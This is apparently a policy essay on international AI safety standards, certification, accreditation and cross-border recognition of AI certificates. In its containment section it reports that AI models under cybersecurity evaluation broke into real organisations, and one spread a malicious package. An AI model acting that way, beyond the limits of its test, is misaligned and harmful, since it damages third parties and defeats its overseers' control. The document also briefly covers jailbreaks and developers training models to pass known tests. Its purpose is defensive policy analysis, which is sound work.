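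Violations of AI testing standards can be harder to notice than violations of other standards. A company that ignores a compatibility standard, such as the one for barcodes, mostly hurts itself, and its customers soon notice. Radio interference hurts others, but a neighbouring country can detect it and complain to the ITU. A developer that runs only half of a test for dangerous abilities may sell a model that works normally for years. The risk of lawsuits and lost customers gives the developer some reason to test properly, but this reason is weakest for rare disasters, because the damage could be far more than the company could pay.

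### A few countries have most of the developers

The companies that build the most capable models are in a handful of countries. A strict testing rule would cost those countries the most, while people everywhere share the risks. A country with no such companies might support strict rules because they would cost it little, or oppose them because they could make useful models more expensive.

*Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers the UN's AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2026. Someone there asked Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, how poorer countries could get real power over AI rules, and she replied that agreement among 193 member states was "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas, then the ITU's deputy secretary-general, thought binding global rules were essentially unachievable in the current political climate.

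The UN launched a commission on AI at the same summit. It has more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE, but nobody from the American or Chinese governments. It also has no members from civil society or universities, which critics objected to in an open letter. The commission can promote access to AI but cannot make rules.

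### The United States and China

The United States has largely left AI development to the market, and the European Union has emphasised regulation. According to Stokel-Walker, China has combined state investment with aggressive participation in standards organisations.

Chinese organisations are active in the ITU. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-backed institute, leads work to turn F.748.44, the ITU's Recommendation on benchmarks for foundation models, into a working test system. In July 2026 the ITU launched a group on AI in robots and other machines, with Chinese leadership, and another on verifying the identity of AI agents. The second group's supporters include Huawei and China Mobile, but also the French company Thales and the governments of France and South Korea. China has also proposed a new international organisation for AI.

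Arnaud Taddei, a strategist at the American company Broadcom who chairs the ITU's study group on security, complained at the summit that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is. He said his "friends in China" had planned and organised themselves. This is one participant's impression, but it fits Büthe and Mattli's finding that preparation matters more than economic size.

American aims in the ITU are harder to document. The United States has in the past preferred bodies like the ITU to keep to narrow tasks, as it did over the Universal Postal Union's mission in 2008 and the ITU's telecommunications treaty in 2012. It would probably resist giving the ITU authority over AI safety too. The country has a seat on the ITU's Council, and an American leads the organisation, so it is well placed to limit what the ITU does from the inside.

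The United States also has a strong position in SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, whose secretariat and chair are American. A government that dislikes the direction of one body can take its proposal to another, which political scientists call forum shopping. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), a single organisation often makes the rules in its field with little competition, but AI has at least two such organisations. They could adopt different test methods, and each government could then base its regulations on the one its companies find easier.

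In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. They could use it to identify dangers that both want to test for, such as attacks by criminals who use AI. The agreement does not commit either country to a particular test or let one country check the other's companies. The second payoff table suggests they would need such checks if they agreed on safety rules.

### Secrecy and access

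Testers need access to a model to check it properly, but companies have reasons to limit that access. A tester with a copy could leak it or learn how to build a competitor. A government may not want foreigners to examine a model that its own intelligence services use.

Testers also need to keep their questions secret, because a score means little if the model has trained on them. Developers want to see those questions, and testers want to examine models that developers want to keep private. A testing laboratory can send its questions over the internet without direct access to the model, but the developer's computers then receive every question.

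So far, companies have mostly decided for themselves how much to show, as OpenAI did with o1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Secrecy makes the safety problem worse because it makes violations harder to detect. Suppose inspectors would catch half of all violations with full access and a fifth with limited access. If the penalty for getting caught is four points, the average penalty per violation would be two points with full access but only 0.8 with limited access, which is less than the one point a violator gains by skipping the tests.

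### Different values

Countries have different rules on how much bias to allow. In the United States, a rule of thumb treats hiring as possibly discriminatory if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most favoured group's. If a program selects 50 of every 100 men who apply, it has to select at least 40 of every 100 women to meet that threshold. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, one of whom said that using a system built to that rule would be illegal in the United Kingdom because British equality law is different.

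Governments also disagree about content. One may want a chatbot to refuse to criticise the country's leaders, while another may protect such criticism as free speech. A shared test of harmful answers would have to leave out this subject or fail one country's chatbots for obeying its laws.

The disagreement can be about a basic concept, such as risk. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, and ISO and IEC already had a management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission said it had rejected this standard for that purpose because the standard's objectives and definition of "risk" differed fundamentally from the Act's. The Act defines risk by the likelihood and severity of harm, while ISO management standards usually define it as the effect of uncertainty, which can include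 a threat to a company's own plans.

Standards committees are not well equipped to settle such questions. Their members have to object on technical grounds, so a delegate with a moral objection needs to find a fault in the method. In *Engineers as Visionaries?*, Büthe discusses the more optimistic view of the scholars JoAnne Yates and Craig Murphy, who see this kind of standards work as "an entirely different realm" from commerce or politics because engineers are committed to the public good. That may be true when engineers share an aim and disagree about how to reach it. But as the Codex vote on ractopamine showed, countries that reject the reasoning behind a limit don't have to accept it just because they lost a vote.

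### Who can afford to take part

Standards work takes a lot of time. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said that some experts, paid generously by large technology companies, spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society representatives struggle to find five.

Interviewees thought that civil society groups, smaller companies and poorer countries were underrepresented. Countries in the Global South sent smaller delegations and often abstained. Büthe (2010), in *Standards for Global Markets*, observed that non-commercial interests tend to have too little representation in standards bodies generally.

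A multinational company also has an advantage under the rule of one country, one vote, because it can place experts on several national committees and influence how each one votes. A charity that works in one country can influence at most one vote.

Interviewees said that some large AI companies, such as OpenAI, were largely absent from traditional standards bodies and preferred newer organisations that work faster. A standards committee may therefore hear a great deal from established technology companies but little from some of those that build the most advanced models.

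Wider participation can also delay agreement. Some interviewees said that people who could attend only some meetings reopened questions on which the others had nearly agreed. Funding regular attendance might help, since the same people could then stay until a draft was finished.

### What Europe asked for

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards to support the AI Act, which was still being negotiated, and in June 2025 it issued an amended request. The standards cover high-risk AI systems, including those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. *AI Act*, a regularly updated note from the European Parliament, reports that as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, which include the most advanced language models.

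JTC 21's work covers most of the steps a company must take to comply with the AI Act. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists drafts on risk management, datasets, bias, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity and conformity assessment, among other topics.

The first deadline was April 2025. That month CEN-CENELEC said the work was behind schedule and would probably continue into 2026 (Kroet, 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*). The second deadline was August 2025 according to the European Parliament's note, but August 2026 according to a presentation published by the Council of the European Union. The later date seems more likely, since the new request came only in June 2025 and the high-risk duties were then due to start in August 2026. Most of the standards were still unfinished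 in October 2026, so the committee missed the deadline in either case.

### Why the drafts were late

Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, blames the scope of the work, limited resources and a timetable that was tight from the start. JTC 21 is also unusually large and diverse for a European standards committee, so agreement takes longer. Smith adds that the EU asked for standards on some subjects where there was no established practice to write down.

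A dozen Commission officials reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025 and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered. The Commission's criteria require reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices.

These explanations are compatible. It is hard to write a precise, reproducible test for something that researchers do not yet know how to measure reliably. It was harder still because the EU published the final text of the Act in July 2024, 14 months after the first request and only nine months before the committee's first deadline.

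Some of the delay may have little to do with AI. Smith points to late standards for medical devices and radio equipment, and to a cement standard whose revision had gone on for more than a decade. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) puts the average time for a European standard at six years, which the Commission wants to cut to four. The first request gave JTC 21 less than two years, which looks unusually short. The committee has not been especially slow compared with the usual European pace.

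### The shortcuts

In September 2025 the technical board of CEN and CENELEC stopped registering new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). ETUC, the European trade union confederation, takes part in the committee.

The next month, the boards of both organisations went further and adopted two exceptional measures, which are described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the working groups would then receive for information and final comments. If a draft did well enough in the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a final vote and deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version.

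CEN-CENELEC said the process remained open because every national body could still vote and anyone could comment during the enquiry. According to the law firm CMS, people inside the organisations have objected that a smaller drafting group weakens consensus. The way comments are handled seems the more serious problem. If a hospital points out during the enquiry that a test misses a dangerous error, the standard may still be published with that flaw, and companies that follow it could be presumed to comply with the law. The Commission would then be the last safeguard, because it can refuse to give the standard this legal effect.

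Skipping the final vote saves about eight weeks and the work of revising the text beforehand. This saving is useful but small compared with delays of a year or more.

### Who writes the European drafts

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work. The Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts, according to a March 2025 questionnaire. It added that an association of small businesses leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. It considered it reasonable for industry to have a central role, because companies have the expertise and are the main users of the standards.

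Outsiders cannot easily check the figure. The membership list shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, and the code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about one another's affiliations. The questionnaire also counted people rather than hours or influence. An "independent" consultant may have technology companies as clients, so the campaigners wanted consultants to declare their clients.

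The EU pays for some wider participation. It gives a total of about €4.2 million a year on average to four organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental groups and small businesses, but this has to cover their work on standards for every subject, from toys to batteries.

The Commission argues that it has no duty to disclose drafts and minutes. An EU court ruled in 2024 that the public must have access to finished standards that form part of EU law, but drafts have no legal effect. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted that the court had not decided whether the same public interest might apply to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026)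 reports that on 27 November she asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards organisations develop these standards.

### The drafts in late 2026

One of the requested standards, EN 18286, was ready by the autumn. It sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first standard in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) reports that it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and that the Commission's decision gave it legal effect on 14 October. A company that follows the standard is presumed to meet Article 17 of the Act, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the standard covers how a company is managed rather than how its AI systems perform.

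The others were still in development. According to catalogue entries from June, the cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), entered public enquiry in May 2026, about eight months late, with publication listed for January 2027. The record-keeping draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), entered enquiry the same month, more than 15 months late, with publication listed for May 2027. The risk management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), also entered enquiry that May.

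### The law waits for the standards

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing its rules for high-risk AI systems. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said this was "not about backing down" and that companies needed standards and guidelines first, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The article also mentions reports that large technology companies had lobbied for easier rules and that Washington had raised concerns.

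In 2026, the EU adopted delays to some of its AI rules. Those for high-risk uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as machinery moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Without the standards, companies would have had to prove compliance in more expensive ways. But if a law cannot take effect until its standards are finished, any company that wants the law delayed benefits when the committee is slow. That gives some participants a motive to raise objections, though it does not show that any of them delayed the work on purpose.

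The new dates may still leave companies little time. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to legal effect. If the record-keeping standard appears at the end of May 2027 and takes as long, companies will have about three months to apply it before the December deadline.

The Commission can write its own requirements, called common specifications, if a standard is missing or inadequate. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, though it was considering guidance to fill the gaps. In October it proposed clearer rules on when to use common specifications and firmer deadlines for the standards it requests. A credible alternative to the standards would weaken any incentive to stall them, but to write one the Commission would have to solve the same technical problems that had slowed the committee.

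## How could an AI certificate be recognised across borders?

A regulator can accept a foreign certificate if it trusts the laboratory that ran the tests, the body that issued the certificate and the organisation that checked both. A worldwide system for building this trust already covers certificates on how companies manage AI, but nobody has extended it to the safety of frontier models. Two other systems offer possible templates. Members of the Common Criteria arrangement accept one another's security certificates for IT products, though mostly for fairly shallow checks. In civil aviation, an international body audits governments rather than airlines, and a 2023 proposal would apply this approach to AI.

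### From the laboratory to the foreign regulator

Suppose a company in Singapore wants to sell a medical chatbot in Canada, and the Canadian regulator wants proof that the chatbot rarely gives dangerous advice. Suppose too that an international standard sets a test and a limit, although no such limit has been agreed yet. Each organisation that helps to supply the proof has an ISO/IEC standard of its own to meet:

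| Organisation | Its job | Standard it must meet | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Tests the chatbot | ISO/IEC 17025 | National accreditor |
| Certification body for products | Decides whether the chatbot meets the standard | ISO/IEC 17065 | National accreditor |
| Certification body for management systems | Audits how the company runs its AI work | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | National accreditor |
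| National accreditor | Assesses laboratories and certification bodies | ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditors from other countries |

To be accredited, a laboratory has to show that its methods are valid, its staff are competent and it has evaluated the uncertainty of its measurements. Accreditation covers particular tests, so a laboratory can't use an accreditation for testing kettles to support its test results for a chatbot.

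The certification body then decides whether the results are good enough. The person who makes this decision must not have taken part in the evaluation, because someone who has spent weeks with a client may be reluctant to fail it. The accreditor examines both organisations, partly by watching their staff at work, and must not sell testing or certification itself.

The Canadian regulator may know nothing about Singapore's accreditor, so accreditors also evaluate one another. If an accreditor passes, the other members of the recognition arrangement treat reports and certificates from the bodies it has accredited as technically equivalent to those issued in their own countries. UKAS, the British accreditor, describes the aim as being accredited once and accepted everywhere.

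### A single arrangement since 2026

The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) used to run separate arrangements for laboratories and certification bodies. Their successor, the Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), has merged these arrangements. It is a non-profit society registered in New Zealand, not a treaty organisation. According to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2025), six regional bodies continue to support the evaluations of national accreditors.

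The change did not interrupt the recognition of existing certificates. Global ACI's letter to regulators, *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), reports that most former members had transferred by 14 April. Global ACI expects the old IAF and ILAC marks to stay in use until at least January 2029.

The arrangement commits only accreditors, not governments, so for the Singaporean certificate to count in Canada, the Canadian regulator has to write the arrangement into its own rules. Global ACI offers regulators a model clause that accepts results from any body whose accreditor has signed the arrangement "for the relevant standard and scope". A regulator that adopts the clause doesn't have to negotiate with each country separately, but it does have to name a standard, and there is none yet for frontier AI.

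Accreditation also does not show whether the standard suits the importing country. Agarwal and Nene describe a 2023 Indian standard for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems, which includes a certification process. An Indian laboratory could apply it correctly and still issue a certificate of little use in a country whose law defines fairness differently.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

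The accreditation system already covers one kind of AI certificate, for management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. The Asia Pacific Accreditation Cooperation, a regional body, includes AI management systems in its overview of members' technical expertise (APAC, 2026).

To get the certificate, a company decides which of its activities the system will cover, lists the controls it applies and justifies leaving out any others in the standard. Auditors then check a sample of records and interview staff. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit at least once a year in between.

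Suppose the company's policy forbids it to release a chatbot until a named manager has reviewed the test results. The auditors can check whether the manager did so for the last five releases. But if the policy lets the manager approve a chatbot that gives dangerous advice in 5 per cent of cases, the company can release that chatbot and still pass the audit. A foreign regulator can therefore learn from the certificate that the company has a process and seems to use it, but not how often the chatbot gives dangerous advice. Having a process is useful if something goes wrong later and someone has to find out who approved what. The regulator should also read the certificate's scope, because it may cover a different product or only one part of the company.

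Management may still be worth certifying because criteria for it can last longer than technical ones. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) recommended that AI certificates emphasise criteria of lasting value, such as ethics training for developers, and adjust technical criteria as the technology changes. A training requirement can still apply after many models have been replaced, but only because it depends so little on what any particular model does.

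Cihon and colleagues also warned that a certificate can become largely symbolic. ISO/IEC 42006 should reduce this risk. It sets requirements for certifiers' competence, structure and procedures, which they must meet in addition to ISO/IEC 17021-1 (ISO/IEC, 2025).

One of its rules, on conflicts of interest, bars certification bodies from consulting for the clients they certify, since auditors could otherwise end up assessing their own advice. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), the Indian accreditor's form for assessing these bodies, reproduces the ban, which covers management systems for AI, information security, data protection and risk management. A firm therefore can't certify a company if it helps write that company's AI risk policy or acts as its external data protection officer.

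Certification bodies don't seem to rely entirely on mutual recognition. In March 2026 the British standards body BSI, which also sells certification, announced that it had added an American accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 to its British and Dutch ones. BSI (2026) presents this as a world first. If buyers everywhere accepted one accreditation, the other two would add little. Some customers may prefer an accreditor they know, or have contracts that require a national one.

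### How the Common Criteria work

Governments have more experience with certificates for the security of IT products. The Common Criteria are a shared set of rules for evaluating products such as firewalls and smart cards. A company describes what its product should protect and against which threats, a laboratory checks the claims, and a national certification body reviews the work and issues a certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which began with five countries in 1998, members accept one another's certificates.

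The arrangement has two classes of member. Issuing members run their own certification schemes, while accepting members recognise the certificates without issuing any. Common Criteria's *News and Events* counts 18 issuing schemes after Poland and Qatar qualified in early 2023. A country can also move from issuing to accepting, as New Zealand did in November 2022 after running a scheme jointly with Australia. Cyprus, represented by its Digital Security Authority, joined as an accepting member in July 2025.

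A new member needs the unanimous consent of the existing ones. A country that wants to issue certificates also has to let experts from other members follow its certification body through real evaluations. After that, other members assess each certification body, normally at least once every five years. They look at both its paperwork and how it reached its decisions.

Members have to recognise certificates only up to a certain level of evaluation. The Common Criteria have seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs), which describe how thoroughly evaluators checked a product rather than how secure it is. At EAL2 they test the product and study its basic design, and at EAL4 they also examine some of the source code. Members used to recognise certificates up to EAL4 for all products, but a 2014 revision of the arrangement lowered the limit to EAL2, except for products that follow a collaborative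 protection profile, which members still recognise up to EAL4. Such a profile is a set of requirements and evaluation methods that experts from several countries have written for one type of product.

*Certified Products*, the official Common Criteria list, includes, for example, a program called NetIQ Identity Manager 4.7, which Sweden certified in 2020 at a level slightly above EAL3. Because there was no collaborative profile, other members had to recognise only the part of the evaluation that EAL2 requires. A foreign buyer could read the rest and find it convincing, but the buyer's government had not promised to accept it.

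Germany's BSI, the federal information security office (unrelated to the British body), describes an agreement among some European countries that has a special domain for smart cards and allows recognition at higher levels. When it took effect, only the national bodies of Germany, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom qualified to issue certificates at those levels. Smart cards hold bank details and passport data, so attackers have good reason to spend time on them, and few laboratories can imitate such attackers well.

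A member may refuse a certificate if accepting it would conflict with the member's laws, particularly when the member wants the product to protect classified information. A government can therefore accept a foreign certificate for a firewall in its schools but insist on its own evaluation for its intelligence service.

### What could carry over to AI

An AI arrangement could copy the two classes of member. Few countries have a laboratory that can test a frontier model well, but a country without one could still accept certificates from countries that have one. The arrangement could also copy the limit on recognition. Members might accept one another's results for tests that only involve prompting a model, since another laboratory can repeat these fairly easily. For tests that require expert attackers or access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), members could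 delay recognition until they had written a common method, or leave it to a smaller group.

The exception for classified information would probably matter more in AI. Governments might treat a model's ability to plan cyberattacks as a national security question even if the model was going to be used in a hospital. If the exception applied to every such case, the arrangement would cover bias and accuracy but not the most serious dangers.

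Who issues the certificates also matters. Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* lists a body within the Communications Security Establishment, an electronic intelligence agency, as Canada's contact. Such agencies know a lot about security, but a foreign AI company may not want to show them its model. China does not belong to the Common Criteria arrangement, so the arrangement is no evidence that the United States and China would accept each other's certificates.

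Common Criteria certificates have another weakness that AI certificates could share. A certificate confirms the claims in the company's description of its product, and a narrow description is easier to evaluate. If a developer claimed only that its chatbot resisted jailbreaks in English, the certificate could be accurate even if nobody had tested the chatbot in Telugu. A shared profile listing the languages and dangers to test would prevent this, but the members would have to agree on the list.

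### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries. The organisation would set minimum standards for regulation and check whether each country had adopted them in law and could enforce them. National regulators would inspect the companies, which avoids foreign inspection. Two of the paper's 12 authors worked at Microsoft.

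As one possible standard, Trager and colleagues suggest that countries require three kinds of licence:

- for developing and releasing a model trained with more than a set amount of computation, such as 10²⁴ operations;
- for companies that train such models, which would have to show that their systems are secure;
- for data centres above a certain size, such as 1,000 specialised chips, which would have to refuse service to unlicensed companies and projects.

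Trade restrictions would give countries an incentive to seek certification. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with any AI from an uncertified country. They could also stop exporting AI chips to uncertified countries. A stronger version would make these bans a condition of certification, so a government that failed to enforce them would be breaking the rules. Most treaties instead rely on governments finding the political will to punish violators.

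The strength of this pressure depends on the certified countries' share of the market. Suppose the regulations would cost a country's companies $1 billion a year, and they earn a 20 per cent profit on AI exports of $9 billion. If they would lose all their sales to certified countries by staying out, joining makes financial sense only if those countries buy more than $5 billion of the exports. A small group of importers would therefore have little effect, while a group that included most large markets could persuade the country to join.

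A country that cannot afford a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but would still impose any penalties itself. Trager and colleagues expect this service to reduce costs and let poorer countries enter the market sooner.

### How aviation audits states

The proposal borrows mainly from aviation, shipping and the rules against money laundering. In aviation, ICAO sets standards and has audited its member states since 1999. The auditors examine a country's aviation laws, its regulator, and practical matters such as licensing and how it resolves safety problems. If they find that a country can't properly oversee its airlines, airports or aircraft, they can declare a "significant safety concern".

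ICAO cannot ground an airline. Each country decides how to respond to its findings, and some run their own checks. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses whether foreign regulators meet ICAO standards and can restrict airlines from countries whose regulators don't, including airlines that are themselves very safe.

Foreign governments can draw different conclusions from the same audit, as they did with Thailand. In early 2015, an ICAO audit found serious problems in how Thailand's regulator certified airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights that spring, and ICAO published a significant safety concern in June. The FAA lowered Thailand's rating in December, but the European Union decided the same month not to ban Thai airlines. Thailand responded to the audit by reorganising its regulator and recertifying its airlines. ICAO lifted the concern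 in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore the higher rating until 2025.

ICAO also helps countries that fail its audits. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained local staff, and three other countries donated courses. An AI organisation would need similar help from countries with experienced regulators, because a trade ban does not give a country the skills to test models.

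Trager and colleagues support their comparison with two results. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite an enormous increase in passengers, and the share of countries that complied with the money-laundering rules rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. The fall in accidents is weak evidence for audits, because ICAO had no audit programme for most of that period, and aircraft, navigation and pilot training all improved. The rise in compliance shows that countries changed their laws and practices under outside pressure. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is much harder to measure whether those countries reduced money laundering.

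### Objections to certifying countries

Customs officers can see which country an aircraft comes from, but they cannot tell whether a car was designed with the help of an uncertified AI model, because a company could use one over the internet and leave no trace in the car. Trager and colleagues recognise that software is harder to control than physical goods, and they expect export controls to develop further. Restrictions on chips or on the sale of AI services would be easier to enforce than a ban on all products made with the help of uncertified AI, so a first version of the scheme might be better without that ban.

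An international organisation could also leak technical secrets. The proposal reduces this danger by leaving inspections to each country's regulator, so that foreign inspectors don't need access to the leading companies. But the people who write the standards may still need to know secret methods. For example, a more efficient way to train models could make a limit of 10²⁴ operations too high. Trager and colleagues suggest following the International Atomic Energy Agency, which shows national intelligence to only a few staff. A government could also recommend a standard without revealing its technical basis, though other governments would then have less reason to accept it. Trager and colleagues expect these measures to help but not to solve the problem.

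The same design makes cheating easier. If a government wants its own company to win a race, its regulator may overlook a missing test, and an auditor who sees only the regulator's files may never find out. The problem is milder for ICAO auditors, because a government that ignores unsafe aircraft puts its own passengers at risk, and crashes are hard to hide.

Countries' rules may also be too different to judge against one standard. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the 20 jurisdictions addressed the same four functions, often in similar terms, but differed in nearly everything else. Of the 17 that defined general-purpose AI, only the European Union and South Korea combined a definition with a numerical threshold. Their thresholds differ, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is above the EU's threshold for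 extra safety duties (10²⁵) but below South Korea's (10²⁶).

This is less of a problem if auditors judge results rather than the wording of laws. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets the rules against money laundering, assesses countries against 11 outcomes and lets each country choose how to achieve them. An AI organisation could likewise check whether a regulator learns about every dangerous model before release. It would still need to define "dangerous", and governments have not agreed on a test for that.

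Trager and colleagues argue that the trade bans look compatible with WTO law, which permits measures that protect safety or essential security interests unless they are disguised protectionism. They add that it is debatable whether the existing agreements apply to AI at all. The bans would be easier to defend if they were based on an international standard rather than one written by a small group of allies.

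The largest difficulty in 2026 is that the United States has no federal licensing system for frontier AI, whereas the proposal assumed that leading countries would soon introduce licensing or something close to it. If the organisation already existed, its members would have to refuse to certify the country that supplies many of their best models and chips, or lower the standard to let it in. A ban would probably hurt most members more than it hurt American companies. The proposal suggests that a small group of countries could start the organisation and expand it later. This would let them develop the audits, but the threat of losing access to their markets would influence only countries that need those markets.

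### Who would audit, and against what

Demand for AI auditors grew in 2026, but there was no international scheme. Illinois's SB 315 and California's registry of AI auditors both rely on outsiders to examine AI companies. On 29 September, the US president and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

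Earlier that month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that evaluators from outside organisations be embedded in AI companies. Anthropic committed to the idea, and OpenAI promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator can see a model during training and talk to the people who build it, which a laboratory that only sends prompts can't do. But the evaluator may come to depend on the company's goodwill for that access.

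An audit needs something to compare the company with. Financial auditors use accounting rules that the company did not write, so an investor can compare two sets of accounts. AI auditors could use several texts, but each would answer a different question:

| Audit against | What a clean report would tell a foreign regulator |
|---|---|
| The company's own safety policy | The company did what it said it would |
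| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company manages its AI work in an orderly way |
| A state's or country's law | The company met that government's requirements |
| An international test standard with limits | The model passed a test that the regulator also recognises |

The last would be the most useful abroad, but nobody has written it. Until someone does, auditors will probably rely on the first most often, because it needs no agreement between companies. A company can then improve its chances of passing by making its policy vaguer. A register of auditors can help a customer find an auditor, but it doesn't solve this problem, because two auditors on the same register may still judge a company by different rules.

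Audit laws could prevent some duplication by requiring auditors to record their evidence in a common format. A French regulator might reject the conclusion of an Illinois audit but accept its test logs, and would then have to repeat only part of the work.

### Laboratories that can contain a model

Laboratories that test AI also need to protect the outside world from their tests. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In the same month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

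ISO/IEC 17025 does not deal with this danger very well. It requires a laboratory's facilities to be suitable and not to affect the validity of its results. This protects the test from outside influences, such as a draught that cools the kettle, but does not prevent the test from causing harm outside the laboratory. A laboratory could measure a model's hacking ability accurately even if the model attacked somebody else's computers during the test.

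Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes follow separate rules on containment, and an accreditation scheme for AI could add something similar. It could require a laboratory to:

- block all outside connections unless the test needs a particular one;
- try to break out of its own test environment before putting a model in it;
- use invented targets whose names and addresses can't lead to real organisations;
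- have someone watch the test who can stop it immediately;
- report any escape to the accreditor and to the people affected.

An accreditor should see these measures working, not just read the written procedures, because a single wrong setting can connect a test to the internet. The strictest rules could apply only to tests of dangerous abilities, since a laboratory that tests a chatbot with questions about job applicants does not need the same protection.

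Containment also affects whether countries recognise each other's certificates. If a laboratory's test accidentally leads to an attack on a hospital in another country, that country will probably stop trusting the laboratory's certificates, even if they are accurate. A recognition arrangement would need a way to suspend one laboratory quickly without suspending all the others that its accreditor oversees.

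### When a new version needs a new certificate

A certificate for a management system can remain valid after a change of model more easily than a product certificate can, because it covers how the company works. Common Criteria certificates name a particular version of a product and expire. sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, a searchable database, lists an American certificate for version 24.2R2 of the operating system on a Juniper network switch, issued on 1 June 2026 and due for archiving two years later. A French smart-card certificate issued the same day lasts five years. Members that accept each other's certificates therefore still differ on how long the certificates last.

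If a company changes a certified product, it can send the certification body its own analysis of the effects. If the body agrees that the change is minor, such as a new colour scheme on a firewall's control panel, it extends the certificate to the new version. A major change, such as a new method of encrypting passwords, requires another evaluation, though the laboratory can reuse evidence that still applies.

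This works because engineers can usually trace which parts of a program a change affects, but they can't do so reliably with a language model. If a developer trains a model further on legal documents, its answers to medical questions may change too, because the same weights produce both. The size of a change is also a poor guide to its effect. One new sentence in a chatbot's standing instructions can make it refuse more or fewer requests.

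An AI certificate would have to identify everything that could affect the assessment's result: the exact weights, the standing instructions, the safeguards, the tools the model can use and any compression. If any of these changed, the new version would be uncertified until someone had checked it. But repeating the full assessment after every change would be impractical. If a developer updates a chatbot every two weeks and an assessment takes six, the laboratory would have to do 156 weeks of work a year, and each version would be replaced before its certificate arrived.

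A certification body could instead require a short set of tests after every change and a full assessment after a large one. Suppose 24 of the year's 26 updates are small and need two working days of testing each, while the other two need six weeks each. The total testing time would fall to about 22 weeks. The laboratory should choose the short tests and keep them secret, since a developer that knew them could train the model to pass. If the results moved by more than an agreed amount, the certificate would lapse and a full assessment would follow.

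Some changes should always void the certificate, whatever the short tests show. These include new weights from a fresh training run, the removal of a safeguard, and access to a tool that lets the model act on its own, such as one that runs code or sends money. A discovery about an old version may matter just as much. If someone finds a reliable jailbreak for a certified chatbot, the evidence behind the certificate no longer holds, even though the product hasn't changed. The certification body would have to be able to suspend the certificate that day and tell every regulator that had accepted it.

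## Who should belong to an AI standards body, and how should its votes count?

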